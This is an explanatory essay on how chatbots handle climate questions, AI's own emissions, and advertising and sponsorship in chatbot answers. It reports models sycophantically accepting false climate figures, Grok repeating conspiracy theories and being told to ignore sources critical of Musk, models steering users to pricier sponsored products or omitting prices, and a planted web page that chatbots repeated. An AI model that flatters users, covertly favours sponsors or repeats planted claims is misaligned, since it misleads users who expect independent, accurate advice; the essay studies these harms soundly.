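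In that case, a measure of customer satisfaction did make a chatbot more sycophantic, and OpenAI gave that measure more weight than its testers' doubts. But the commercial motive for sycophancy has limits. OpenAI reversed the update once users mocked it, and companies that sell to hospitals, banks and engineers lose business if their models agree with everything.

Differences between models also make a purely commercial explanation less convincing. In EcoEval, OpenAI's GPT-5 was among the least sycophantic models, while its GPT-4.1 mini and nano were among the most, even though all three came from the same company with the same commercial interests. The mini and nano models are small and cheap, so limited ability or less careful training is a more likely reason for the gap. Nobody has shown that a company chose sycophancy in climate answers because it was profitable. More plausibly, companies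 measured users' approval, which is easy to do, and were slower to measure whether a model held to the facts.

### Do chatbots lean green?

Conservative critics have the opposite complaint from Global Witness, that chatbots present environmentalist opinion as fact. Some evidence supports them on questions of attitude. *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026) asked models including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Mistral Large how concerned they were about climate change, 100 times each. Every answer was "extremely" or "very" concerned. When an earlier survey asked people the same question, 49% chose one of those options and 26% expressed little or no concern.

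A model has no concern to report, so this result describes only the text it produces when asked about its feelings. The uniformity is still striking, because about half of the human respondents gave an answer that these models never gave.

Kunkel and colleagues found a milder lean when they gave 31 models 17 questions from a 2024 survey of 2,552 people in Germany. The questions covered how people think and feel about the environment. Nineteen models scored higher than the average German on both thinking and feeling, and four scored lower on both. Twenty-two of the 31 fell within the range that covers about 68% of Germans. Both Grok models were among the six lowest. Scores showed no clear relationship with a model's size or country of origin, which makes it harder to attribute the lean to any one company's values.

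The models also gave lower estimates of the cost of CO₂ emissions than their pro-environmental survey scores would suggest. Most put the cost at between 50 and 200 euros a tonne. The German Environment Agency, which employs two of the study's authors, estimates the damage at 300 euros.

EcoEval's policy test also suggests that models favour green answers, though less clearly. Lechtenbörger and colleagues asked models to write a climate policy by choosing values for 16 measures, and the models mostly chose values that would cut emissions. But the request was for a climate policy, which most people would take to mean one that limits climate change. When asked for newspaper articles, the models refused requests for invented denial more often than requests for invented alarm, at about 17% compared with 9%. When asked for tweets, they refused denial slightly less often than alarm, at 21% compared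 with 23%. Claude 4 Sonnet was the only model to refuse more than half of the requests. A group in KICLEI's position could therefore have used almost any of these models to write false climate articles, and so could a group that wanted to exaggerate the danger.

The critics' most serious evidence on factual accuracy comes from Tenzin Tamang and Ruilin Zheng. In *AI sees Climate Change as Hotter than Human Experts* (Tamang, 2025), they took statements about the impacts of climate change from the IPCC's 2023 synthesis report and compared the experts' assessments with those of language models. The models frequently overestimated the impacts, and did so even more when the researchers asked them to answer as a climate scientist. *CLIMATE IN THE MACHINE*, a doctoral thesis from City University of Hong Kong, seems to describe the same work and specifies that the models came from the GPT family.

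Overstating the impacts of climate change is a real distortion, and it runs against the interests of the oil industry. A reader told that an impact is more severe than the IPCC thinks is as misinformed as one told that it is trivial. The most likely source is the training text, in which alarming news stories greatly outnumber the IPCC's carefully qualified sentences. Telling a model to answer as a climate scientist may make the overstatement worse, because the scientists in that text are often those journalists have quoted about disasters. Neither explanation has been tested, and newer models may behave differently.

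Other criticism is about how chatbots argue. *AI models and their “knowledge” of climate change* (2026), an essay on climatologist Judith Curry's website, objects that ChatGPT treats consensus "as empirical validation" and confuses precautionary policy with settled fact. The first objection has some merit, since agreement among scientists is not a measurement and a good answer would also mention the physical evidence behind it. But the ChatGPT reply it criticises concluded that human influence has significantly altered the climate, which is what the IPCC found. The essay also says that the AI "is not lying" and is only reproducing patterns in its training text, so it doesn't accuse the developer of deliberate steering.

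*United Nations Complains AI Models are Not Adhering to their Climate Brainwashing* (Worrall, 2026), on the sceptical website Watts Up With That, mocked the UNESCO report and implied in its headline that the models had departed from an official line. They did so only because a user objected, sometimes with fabricated evidence. In EcoEval, models also accepted climate figures that were twice the true value, so they are likely to defer to an activist who overstates the problem much as they do to a sceptic who denies it.

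The critics are therefore partly right about attitudes and, for some older models, about exaggeration. But they are wrong to count a plain statement that people are warming the planet as part of the same lean.

### What an audit can show about intent

Grok 4 was one of the least sycophantic models in EcoEval. When a simulated user insisted that the air contained 843.5 parts per million of CO₂, it replied that the figure was "definitely" wrong and cited NOAA and NASA. A few months later, in Global Witness's test, Grok repeated conspiracy theories to a user who had said nothing about climate. An auditor who ran only one of these tests would have reached a confident but incomplete conclusion about Grok.

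Lechtenbörger and colleagues reached Grok 4 through the developer interface, with its search tools switched off, and asked for numbers. Global Witness asked the public chatbot open questions. The public version comes with xAI's instructions, which the company had repeatedly changed that summer, and can draw on posts from X. The instructions and posts are the obvious possible explanations for the different results, but Harry's introduction and the more open questions may have been enough to produce the difference on their own.

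Lechtenbörger and colleagues also noticed slight differences between the answers other chatbots gave through the developer interface and in their web applications. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compared how often each model flattered or validated the user when sent the same 1,000 personal dilemmas by both routes. Audits that use the developer interface are easier to automate and repeat, but they may not describe what the public sees.

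April and Harry used the same chatbots in the same period, so training text alone can't explain why their answers differed so much. Meta AI answered both users similarly, so such a large shift was avoidable. If Global Witness had also put Harry's questions to Grok through the developer interface, with and without search, it could have learned whether the model or the material from X was responsible. These comparisons would not reveal what anyone at xAI wanted. The *New York Times* came closer to showing intent because it could match changes in Grok's answers to dated instructions and to Musk's public complaints.

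Audits can, however, establish what a company knew. A developer that released a sycophantic model in 2023 could say that nobody had measured the problem on climate questions. Since November 2026, every large developer has had access to a public report bearing UNESCO's name that describes the problem. If next year's models still change their answer about the cause of global warming at the first objection, their developers will have released them knowing of the fault. That would be evidence that the developers tolerate the fault, and perhaps that they put commercial interests first, but not that they want to mislead people about the climate.

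## What AI companies say about AI's own emissions

AI developers have more to gain from a favourable answer about AI's own emissions than from one on any other climate question. OpenAI has little direct stake in what ChatGPT says about TotalEnergies, but when someone asks whether using ChatGPT is bad for the climate, the answer concerns OpenAI's own product. AI companies need enormous amounts of electricity, and they need officials to approve their data centres and the power plants that supply them. People who think AI is harming the climate may use it less, oppose a data centre near their home or vote for stricter rules.

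### How much electricity, and from where

The International Energy Agency (IEA) compiles energy statistics and forecasts for governments. Its publication *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts the electricity use of the world's data centres at 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025, 17% more than in 2024, and projects about 950 TWh in 2030. World electricity consumption in 2025 was 28,600 TWh, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026), so data centres used about 1.7% of the total. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* estimated their share at 1.5% for 2024.

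Data centres also store files, stream films and process payments, so only part of this is AI. But electricity use in centres built mainly for AI grew by 50% in 2025, and the IEA expects it to triple by 2030. People arguing about AI and the climate can pick accurate numbers that suit their case. A company can say that all data centres will account for only about 2% of the power sector's emissions in 2035, while a critic can say that data centres' emissions will have doubled by then, to around 350 million tonnes a year, when most countries are trying to cut theirs.

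Some of the new power comes from fossil fuels. Tech Policy Press' *The Great Green AI Hoax Machine* cites an IEA forecast that gas and coal will meet more than 40% of the added demand from data centres through 2030. American developers who don't want to wait years for a grid connection are also building gas plants on site. The IEA thinks 15 to 27 gigawatts of such plants may be powering data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States.

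xAI's plant in Southaven, Mississippi, is the best-known example. It supplies Colossus 2, a data centre just across the state line in Memphis where the company trains Grok. The grid could not deliver enough electricity on the company's schedule, as Gaffney, in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*, explains, so it brought in gas turbines on trailers. By July 2026 state regulators had counted 69 of them, more than double the number the company had previously acknowledged, and the plant had a capacity of about 1,775 megawatts.

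The energy-data firm Cleanview estimates that an AI data centre can earn $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt. The IEA calculates that a reliable on-site gas plant needs 30% to 70% more capacity than the data centre uses. On those figures, a plant the size of Southaven's could support computing that earns roughly $10 billion to $16 billion a year. These are industry estimates and don't come from xAI's accounts, but they show why a company would rather burn gas now than wait for a cleaner supply.

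In July 2025, Mississippi's regulator told xAI that its gas turbines needed no air permits because they were mobile and temporary. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued in April 2026, and the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case. In July, the company said it would take a year to remove the unpermitted turbines (Campbell, 2026, *SpaceXAI says it will take a year to fully remove unpermitted gas*). On 30 October, a federal judge let the case proceed and ruled that the turbines do not count as mobile sources (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). In November, a state board upheld the permit for 41 permanent turbines (Ireland, 2026, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*).

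The lawsuit is about smog, not climate change. The NAACP says the turbines it counted in April could emit 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. A simple gas turbine emits about half a tonne of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, so by a rough estimate, a 1,775-megawatt plant running at half capacity would emit nearly 4 million tonnes a year.

### 154 claims that AI will help the climate

The industry's main answer to figures like these is that AI will prevent more emissions than it causes. Google said for years that AI could cut global emissions by 5% to 10% by 2030, about as much as the European Union emits. It used the figure in April 2025 in a document on EU policy. The energy analyst Ketan Joshi traced the figure to a 2021 blog post by the consulting firm BCG, which had based it on its "experience with clients". By then it had appeared in published papers and in Fortune.

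In *The AI Climate Hoax*, Joshi (2026) checked such claims systematically. DeSmog's *Big Tech Accused of AI ‘Greenwashing’* reports that six campaign groups backed the work, including Beyond Fossil Fuels, Friends of the Earth and CAAD, the coalition that examined Grokipedia. Joshi has worked for renewable energy companies. Neither he nor the groups are neutral, but he published the full list of claims, so anyone can check how he graded them.

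He looked for statements that an AI technology would lead to a material net cut in greenhouse gas emissions, and found 154 in eight documents. For each one, he recorded the kind of AI involved and the strongest evidence cited. Of these claims, 26% cited a published academic paper. Another 29% cited a company's website or report, 8% cited news media, institutions, campaign groups or unpublished research, and 36% cited nothing.

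Some of the citations were very weak. The IEA's 2025 report on AI and energy said that AI tools could cut material waste in construction by up to half, and cited the website of a company that sells cost estimates to builders. Its source for the claim that AI had cut a cruise line's fuel use by 5% was a maritime website that names no human authors.

These percentages measure how well the documents were referenced, not how many of the claims are true. The cruise line may well have saved 5% of its fuel. But Green Web Foundation's *Report exposes Big Tech’s AI climate hoax* called 74% of the industry's claims "unproven". That figure covers everything outside the 26%, so it treats a claim supported by a government report the same as one with no support.

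"The industry" is also a loose description of the sample. Four of the eight documents came from Microsoft and one from Google. Two were chapters of the IEA report, which staff from several technology companies had reviewed, and the last was a research article by the economist Nicholas Stern and colleagues. None came from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Anthropic. The Guardian's article on the study, reposted on e-mc2.gr as *Claims that AI can help fix climate dismissed as greenwashing*, notes that about a third of the IEA's claims were backed by academic papers, a third by corporate websites and a third by no evidence, while most of Google's and Microsoft's claims had none.

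More importantly, Joshi also found no case in which a consumer chatbot had led to a substantial and verifiable cut in emissions. He sorted the 154 claims into "traditional" AI, such as programs that forecast wind or spot trees in satellite images, and consumer generative AI, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot. Traditional AI accounted for 150 of them. The other four all came from a 2023 Microsoft document, and one was only that Copilot helps programmers write code up to 55% faster.

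Chatbots, however, use most of the power. Joshi cites projections by the energy-equipment company Schneider Electric in which generative AI uses six to fourteen times as much electricity as traditional AI in 2030. He argues that companies use the vague word "AI" to credit chatbots with the achievements of much smaller programs, and compares this to a private-jet maker calling its products "transport" because bicycles are good for the climate.

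His categories somewhat favour that conclusion. He counted "narrow" generative systems as traditional (his example was a chatbot trained only on IPCC reports) and put 17 claims of unclear type in the same group. Many specialised chatbots are general models with extra documents, as KICLEI's was, and run in the same data centres as ChatGPT. But even if all 17 unclear claims had been about consumer chatbots, 86% of all the claims would still be about something else.

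### The evidence that AI cuts emissions

Google told the Guardian that its estimates are based on "a robust substantiation process grounded in the best available science" and that it had published its methods. Microsoft declined to comment, and the IEA did not respond.

Google estimates that the fuel-efficient routes in its Maps app prevented more than 3 million tonnes of emissions in 2025, equal to taking about 700,000 petrol cars off the road. It also estimates that a program that adjusts the timing of traffic lights prevented over 13,000 tonnes. Fuel-efficient routes can plausibly cut emissions, since a driver who burns less fuel emits less. But the Maps total depends on Google's estimate of which route each driver would otherwise have taken, which outsiders can't easily check.

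In its 2025 environmental report, Google said a tool that maps rooftops for solar panels would "help enable" emissions cuts of 6 million tonnes, about 6,000 times the emissions from running the tool. Joshi found in the footnotes that this was the entire saving from the panels. Many of the households that bought panels would presumably have done so without the tool, so its own contribution must be smaller, perhaps much smaller.

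The IEA makes the strongest case for AI. *AI greenwashing* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that the agency suggested in 2025 that AI could lower global emissions by up to 5% by 2035. Energy use causes roughly 38 billion tonnes of CO₂ a year, and 5% of that is 1.9 billion, more than five times what the IEA expects data centres to emit in 2035. In its 2026 analysis, the agency estimates that well-documented uses of AI could save 3% of the world's final energy consumption by 2035. Joshi himself accepts that some of the 154 claims rest on measured reductions.

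If the IEA is right, the companies' basic calculation could be correct. But the IEA's estimate of the energy savings assumes that businesses overcome the barriers to wider use, and its survey found that energy companies lack the digital skills they would need. The savings would come largely from forecasting and control systems, which need little computing. David Rolnick, a computer scientist who helped to found the research group Climate Change AI, has said of such systems and AI that needs far more computing that "we can have the former without the latter."

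An AI company could answer that revenue from chatbots pays for the chips and researchers that the useful programs also rely on, or that chatbots will speed up the search for better batteries. Either prediction might prove true, but a chatbot that presented one as an established benefit would be greenwashing its own industry.

### What the published figures leave out

Companies that disclose their chatbots' energy use usually give a figure for a single prompt. In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that an average ChatGPT query used about 0.34 watt-hours. That August, Google estimated that the median Gemini text prompt used 0.24 watt-hours and emitted 0.03 grams of CO₂. These are tiny amounts. The IEA says a simple text query now typically uses less electricity than a television would over the same time. It estimates that if AI answered every conventional internet search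 this way, the total would be under 4 TWh a year, less than 1% of what data centres consume.

Altman did not explain what he counted as an average query. Google published a method, and its figure includes the energy used by cooling and idle machines but not the energy used to train the model. Training is a large part of the purpose of Colossus 2, where xAI is training Grok. Google's figure also covers only text. According to the IEA, making a video, working through a long chain of reasoning or carrying out a task as an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text reply.

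If a chatbot received a billion prompts a day and each used 0.24 watt-hours, the service would need 240 megawatt-hours a day, or a steady 10 megawatts. If 2% of those prompts instead asked for videos or long research tasks and used 1,000 times as much electricity, those 20 million prompts would need 4,800 megawatt-hours a day. The whole service would then need about 210 megawatts, 21 times as much as before. The median prompt would still use 0.24 watt-hours, because the median describes the prompt in the middle and 98% of prompts would be simple. The company's figure would therefore remain accurate without reflecting the increase in electricity use.

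The IEA reports that the energy used per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, yet the energy consumption of AI-focused data centres still rose by half in 2025. Per-prompt figures don't show that growth, so although they are useful to someone wondering whether to ask a chatbot for a recipe, they are nearly useless to a town deciding whether to approve a power plant.

Google also lowers its carbon figure by crediting itself with the clean power it buys, some of which enters the grid far from the data centre that answers the prompt. Its figure of 0.03 grams for 0.24 watt-hours works out at 125 grams per kilowatt-hour, about a quarter of what a simple gas turbine emits. Companies calculate their total emissions in much the same way. Joshi's report compares these adjusted totals with estimates based on the power each company draws from the grid. It finds that most of the large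 technology companies are moving away from their climate targets even on the adjusted numbers. Google and Microsoft also leave some categories of supplier emissions out of the totals they measure against their targets.

Google, Microsoft and Meta have all said that AI is driving up their energy use, but Joshi found that none of them discloses how much of the growth is due to AI. Outsiders have to estimate AI's emissions from the number of AI chips sold. Using this method, the researcher Alex de Vries-Gao estimated that AI caused between 32.6 million and 79.7 million tonnes of CO₂ emissions in 2025. Better disclosure by a handful of companies could narrow that range. Google's 3 million tonnes of savings from better driving routes would offset between 4% and 9% of AI's estimated emissions that year. ITU (2026), the UN's telecommunications agency, helped to launch a voluntary pledge at COP31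 that includes support for reporting AI's footprint. World Resources Institute's *Antalya AI Pledge Must Turn Climate Ambition into Accountability* (2026) calls for mandatory disclosure.

### What chatbots say about themselves

As part of a test during COP30, Global Witness had two invented users tell ChatGPT, Grok and Meta AI that a friend had warned against using the chatbot because of its energy and water use. Each user asked, "Should I carry on talking to you?"

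ChatGPT, Grok and Meta AI all acknowledged that AI harms the environment, but they also stressed AI companies' support for renewable energy. ChatGPT said that continuing to use it "can be a net positive" if the conversations helped the user think critically or share accurate information. Grok answered "Absolutely yes -- carry on! Your individual chats aren't tipping the scales." Meta AI suggested that a user whose top concern was the environment might consider limiting their use. Global Witness concluded that the chatbots played down AI's contribution to climate change.

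Grok was right about the individual user. Fifty simple prompts a day for a year would use about 4.4 kilowatt-hours at Google's rate, enough to drive an electric car roughly 25 kilometres. But KICLEI gave its chatbot the same argument about small towns. A better answer would give both the small personal figure and the large total, and would mention that the company publishes little about the total. ChatGPT's "net positive" claim has less support, because clearer thinking doesn't remove carbon dioxide from the air.

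Grok also proposed a social media post announcing that AI was "slashing carbon capture costs by 20%". Global Witness objected that promoting carbon capture is a way to relieve pressure for faster action. That objection is a policy judgement, but the 20% figure would need a source either way.

Global Witness's findings don't show that OpenAI or xAI told its chatbot to defend AI's energy use, and no such instruction has come to light elsewhere. The idea isn't far-fetched, because someone at xAI once told Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk of spreading misinformation. But sycophancy would be a simpler explanation. The user was already using the chatbot and was partly asking for permission to continue, which a sycophantic model would give. And Meta AI gave the most cautious reply, even though its developer has as much to lose as the others.

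The companies' public statements may matter more than any hidden instruction. Google's claim of 5% to 10% spread into papers and magazines without anyone adjusting a model. A chatbot that was trained on those pages or retrieves them could repeat the claim with a respectable citation, and a rival's chatbot would be as likely to do so as Google's own. Critics' mistakes can spread in the same way. DeSmog's article on Joshi's study attributes to the IEA a forecast that data centres' energy needs will quadruple by 2030, but the IEA expects them to roughly double.

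Researchers have tested whether models favour their own makers, though on products rather than emissions. Esben Kran and colleagues published DarkBench, a set of prompts that test for six kinds of manipulative behaviour, including "brand bias", in 2025. They tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral and Google, and concluded that some models are "explicitly designed" to favour their developers' products. Models' answers alone cannot show that the bias was designed. A model may recommend its maker's product because its training text, or a harmless instruction stating its name and abilities, contains more about that product than about others.

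The same approach would work for emissions if every chatbot answered questions about every company. Suppose raters score each answer from 0 to 10 for how favourably it describes a company's climate record. If Gemini's answers average 7 for Google and 5 for OpenAI, while ChatGPT's average 6 for both, Gemini's answers favour Google by two points more than ChatGPT's do. A better climate record at Google can't explain that difference, because both chatbots are describing the same two companies. A generally kinder tone in one chatbot can't explain it either, because that would raise both of its scores.

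## Advertising and paid content in chatbot answers

A chatbot may favour its own developer without any payment, but other companies that want favourable treatment have to place an advertisement beside the answer, pay the developer to change the answer, or fill the web with pages for the chatbot to find. Advertising beside answers is now a large business. There is little sign that any big developer sells changes to the answers themselves. Companies can publish pages for chatbots without anyone's permission, and marketing agencies already offer this service to oil companies.

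### Advertisements in ChatGPT

In 2024 OpenAI CEO Sam Altman called advertising "a last resort" and the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling", according to Search Engine Land. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test ads. Its models are extremely expensive to run, and Fortune (2026) reported that the company expected ads to bring in "low billions" of dollars that year.

The test began in the United States on 9 February. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that by 21 October ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that at the end of August advertising was bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year and ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users. That is less than a dollar a year per user, while a subscriber to ChatGPT Go, the cheapest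 paid plan, pays $96 a year in the United States. OpenAI therefore has a strong incentive to sell more ads.

According to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, ads can appear for adults on the free and Go plans, but not for people on the more expensive plans or for businesses and universities. Free users can turn ads off if they accept fewer messages and tools.

Suppose a free user asks how to heat an old house cheaply. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), software turns the conversation into search queries and lists of numbers that represent its meaning, then looks for matching ads. A language model trained for this job reads the chat and suggests ads. Other checks remove ads that are irrelevant, break the rules or have used up their budget. An auction then picks the winner and sets the price, based on both relevance and the bid.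 The ad appears below the reply with a label, and a separate model writes a neutral introduction to it.

Advertisers on ChatGPT can give hints about which conversations they want their ads to appear in, but they receive only total views and clicks. If the user has left personalisation on, past chats and ChatGPT's stored memories of the user can also affect which ad appears.

OpenAI promises that ads "do not influence ChatGPT's answers". It says that the ad system and the chat model run on separate code, and that the model cannot see an ad unless the user shares it. That design would support the promise, but the description is OpenAI's own. Outsiders could test the promise by asking the same climate and energy questions on free accounts with ads and free accounts with ads switched off. Comparing free accounts with expensive ones would be less useful, because different plans may use different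 models.

Separate code also doesn't remove the developer's own incentives. Advertisers may be unable to change an answer about home heating, but OpenAI earns more if users have more conversations about products. If it trained the chat model on a measure that rises with advertising revenue, the answers could shift towards shopping without any advertiser asking for it. OpenAI says it doesn't optimise for time spent and puts trust ahead of revenue. But the update that made GPT-4o flatter its users shows that a company can distort its own product by choosing the wrong measure.

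In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" from the ads. The test had then been running for about six weeks in one country, and the company did not explain in that update how it measured trust. Trust is also a poor test of whether answers have changed, since people can keep trusting a slanted answer if they don't notice the slant.

### Could an oil company advertise there?

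OpenAI bans political advertising in ChatGPT. Its *Ad policies* (2026), updated on 20 November, disallows ads that argue for or against public policy and gives climate policy as an example. OpenAI also bans ads from government bodies and keeps all ads out of conversations that involve political persuasion or centre on a disaster, so a user asking about a hurricane in progress should not see one.

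A plain question about what causes global warming is harder to classify. It has a factual answer and isn't political persuasion, but software that screens for "contentious" subjects might still exclude it.

OpenAI's rules leave it unclear which ads oil companies can run in ChatGPT. OpenAI accepts ads mainly for household goods, local services, travel, education and digital products, and restricts or disallows most other categories. An oil company's loyalty app for drivers, or its tariff for charging an electric car at home, might qualify as a consumer product. A film about the company's investment in wind farms does not obviously fit any permitted category. There seem to be no documented examples of oil company ads in ChatGPT.

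If OpenAI did accept such a film, its ban on advocacy could favour the advertiser over its critics. A campaign group could not advertise in support of a carbon tax, while an oil company could improve its reputation without mentioning policy. When Twitter announced a ban on political ads in 2019, Elizabeth Warren, a US senator then running for president, complained that fossil fuel companies could still buy ads defending themselves while groups fighting climate change could not buy ads against them. Twitter then loosened its restrictions on ads about causes. OpenAI does prohibit all misleading ads, so it could reject an exaggerated green claim if its reviewers, most of which are automated systems, recognised it.

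Oil companies have paid to appear beside climate searches. In January 2022, the Guardian published an analysis, conducted with the think tank InfluenceMap, of the ads Google showed for 78 climate-related search terms. More than one in five came from companies with significant fossil fuel interests. Those ads appeared above a list of links, whereas a chatbot gives a single answer, and its users are more likely to read only that answer and whatever appears below it.

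The present rules may not last. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, counted four changes between March and August, the latest admitting some advertisers from two sensitive industries. OpenAI says it expects to add more categories. A European Union law that took effect on 27 September bans certain generic environmental claims and limits those based on carbon offsets, according to Ormesher (2026), in *Advertising Contracts with Big Oil Hit Record High*. Advertisers in ChatGPT would presumably have to obey it there.

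### Other chatbots

Microsoft has shown ads since 2023 in the chatbot now called Copilot, and Google places them in its search engine's AI answers. It is less clear whether Google's separate Gemini app will have ads. Google said in January 2026 that it had no current plans for them, but by September The Conversation's *Advertising is coming to AI chatbots* (2026) had named Gemini and ChatGPT as chatbots that were getting ads. Meta uses people's conversations with Meta AI to choose the ads they see on Facebook and Instagram.

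Anthropic has promised to keep Claude free of ads. Its 2026 Super Bowl commercials promoted that promise by showing a chatbot that turned personal questions into sales pitches. In one, a man who wanted to talk to his mother got a pitch for a dating site. Quartz reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman called the commercials "clearly dishonest" because OpenAI doesn't put ads in its chatbot's answers. He had a point about how ChatGPT worked at the time. Anthropic sells mostly to businesses and subscribers, so giving up advertising costs it less.

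Musk proposed something closer to the kind of advertising those commercials mocked. In August 2025 he told advertisers that they would be able to pay to appear in Grok's suggestions, and that the ideal ad would offer a specific solution to the problem the user was trying to solve. It is unclear how far xAI took the plan.

OpenAI has begun testing Sponsored Agents, which its *Reimagining advertising with AI* introduced in September 2026. A user who clicks an ad can start a conversation with a chatbot that the advertiser sponsors. The user has asked to talk to a business and should expect a sales pitch. But a person who starts by asking ChatGPT about heating and ends up asking a gas supplier's agent whether gas is bad for the climate has changed sources without leaving the app. The agent's replies are also difficult to police because it writes new text for each customer, whereas reviewers can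 approve a fixed ad before anyone sees it.

### An auction for every word

A sponsor could buy influence over a chatbot's answer without writing any of it. *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* (Duetting, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2023), a paper largely by researchers at Google, proposes an auction in which companies bid to influence a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The paper is the clearest account of how such a sale could work, although Duetting and colleagues had advertising copy in mind, such as a single ad shared by two companies, and no chatbot company has said that it uses the method for ordinary answers.

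Each party brings a language model that expresses its preferences, in the form of a probability for every possible next word. Each also makes a bid, which is a single number. In the simplest version the auction takes the average of the parties' probabilities, weighted by their bids:

output probability = (w₁ × p₁ + w₂ × p₂) / (w₁ + w₂)

Here w₁ and w₂ are the weights, and p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two parties give to the same word. The system draws a word from the combined probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats this for the next word. Duetting and colleagues proved that if a higher bid always moves the output closer to what the bidder prefers, the auction can charge as a second-price auction does, with a price that depends on what others bid.

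For example, suppose a chatbot must complete "Natural gas is a … fuel" with "fossil", "clean" or "cheap". The probability of "fossil" is 0.8 in a neutral text and 0.1 in a hypothetical gas company's sponsored text. If the neutral text has three times the weight of the sponsored text, the combined probability is (3 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.1) / 4, or 0.625.

| Next word | Neutral text | Sponsor's text | Weighted average, 3 to 1 | Same weights, averaging logarithms |
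|---|---|---|---|---|
| fossil | 80% | 10% | 62.5% | 67% |
| clean | 2% | 70% | 19% | 7% |
| cheap | 18% | 20% | 18.5% | 26% |

The probability of "clean" has risen from 2% to 19%, but "fossil" is still the most likely word, so someone who tested the system once or twice might see nothing wrong. If a long reply included five independent choices like this one, the chance of "clean" appearing at least once would rise from about 10% to 65%.

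The last column shows another method that Duetting and colleagues consider. It averages the logarithms of the probabilities, then rescales the results to add up to 1. This gives the sponsor much less power over words that are unlikely in the neutral text. Under the simple average, a sponsor with a quarter of the weight always gets at least a quarter of the probability it wants for a word. The gas company would get "clean" at least 17.5% of the time, even if the word was plainly false and the neutral model gave it almost no probability. A developer that wanted to sell influence without selling falsehoods would therefore do better to average the logarithms.

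The developer would also have to choose the weight of the neutral text on readers' behalf, because readers don't bid for accuracy the way sponsors bid for their own wording. Cutting that weight from 3 to 1 would give the sponsor's bid more influence and raise the probability of "clean" to 36%.

Disclosure would also be awkward. A newspaper can label a sponsored article at the top, but in a word auction both parties' preferences affect every word. The sponsor has influenced the odds even when the word that appears is "fossil", so an honest label would have to cover the whole reply.

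### Models that know who the sponsor is

A developer or operator could get much the same effect with one line in a system prompt, as KICLEI did for a political purpose. Several research groups have tested how models behave when they are meant to favor a sponsor.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, put models in situations where the company's interest in a sponsored product conflicted with the user's interest. Most of the models favoured the company in many of these situations. In 83% of cases, Grok 4.1 Fast recommended a sponsored product that cost almost twice as much as the alternative. GPT-5.1 interrupted a purchase to bring up a sponsored option in 94% of cases. Concealment was less common, but in 24% of cases Qwen 3 Next left out prices that made the sponsor look bad. The models' behaviour also changed with how wealthy the user seemed.

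A shop is entitled to have its assistant promote the shop's own goods, and a model that does so is following its operator's instructions. This becomes a problem when the user believes the advice is independent, and the model usually has no way to detect that belief.

Users seem to be poor at spotting paid promotion in chatbot answers. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro had 2,012 people choose an e-book to keep, using either an ordinary search engine or a chatbot. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Among people using the search engine, which gave sponsored books better positions, 22.4% chose one, barely more than the 20% expected by chance. The figure was 61.2% when a chatbot promoted those books in conversation.

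Most participants did not notice that the chatbot was steering them, and when Salvi and colleagues told the model to hide its intent, fewer than one in ten did. Adding a "Sponsored" label did not significantly reduce the effect. This suggests that labels may not be enough, although the participants were making a low-stakes choice between free books, and people may be more careful when spending their own money.

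*Ads that Talk Back* (2025), by Brian Tang and colleagues, reports an experiment in which 179 people used a chatbot that wove personalised product ads into its replies. Participants had trouble detecting the ads and preferred the replies that contained hidden ones. This should worry developers that train on users' ratings, because the ratings would reward hidden ads.

All three studies concern products, and none tested claims about climate science. But many decisions that matter for emissions are purchases. A chatbot that steers a homeowner from a heat pump to a gas boiler, or a traveller from a train to a flight, affects emissions without saying anything false about the climate. The experiments apply fairly directly to such cases. They provide much less evidence on whether a sponsor could change what people believe about the cause of warming.

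### Pages written for chatbots to find

Companies that can't buy a chatbot's answer can still try to influence it with web pages written so that chatbots are likely to retrieve and quote them. Marketers call this generative engine optimisation (GEO), after search engine optimisation. According to a *Wall Street Journal* investigation described by PPC Land, a growing number of businesses pay substantial sums to influence what chatbots recommend.

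The name comes from *GEO*, a 2023 paper by Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues that measured how well the methods work. For each question in a large set, the researchers gathered the top five pages from a web search and had a language model write an answer that cited them. They then rewrote one page and measured how much more of the answer came from it. Adding statistics, quotations or references to other sources could raise a page's visibility by up to 40%. Stuffing a page with keywords, an old way of trying to raise its search ranking, had little effect.

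The lowest-ranked pages gained the most visibility. When Aggarwal and colleagues added references to the page that search had ranked fifth, its visibility rose by 115%, while the top-ranked page lost about 30% on average. If an IPCC chapter ranks first for a question and an industry institute's briefing ranks fifth, the institute could gain a good deal from a modest rewrite. The IPCC could use the same methods, and its reports already have plenty of references and statistics. Much of GEO is harmless, since good writers have always supported their claims with evidence. But the model responds to the appearance of evidence, and the experiment did not require the additions to make a page more accurate.

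In February 2026, BBC journalist Thomas Germain showed how little work it can take to get a false claim into chatbot answers. He published an article on his own website with a made-up ranking of technology journalists by how many hot dogs they could eat, and put himself first. Within a day ChatGPT and Google's AI were repeating the claim, but Claude did not. His article had no competition because no other page on the web covered the subject.

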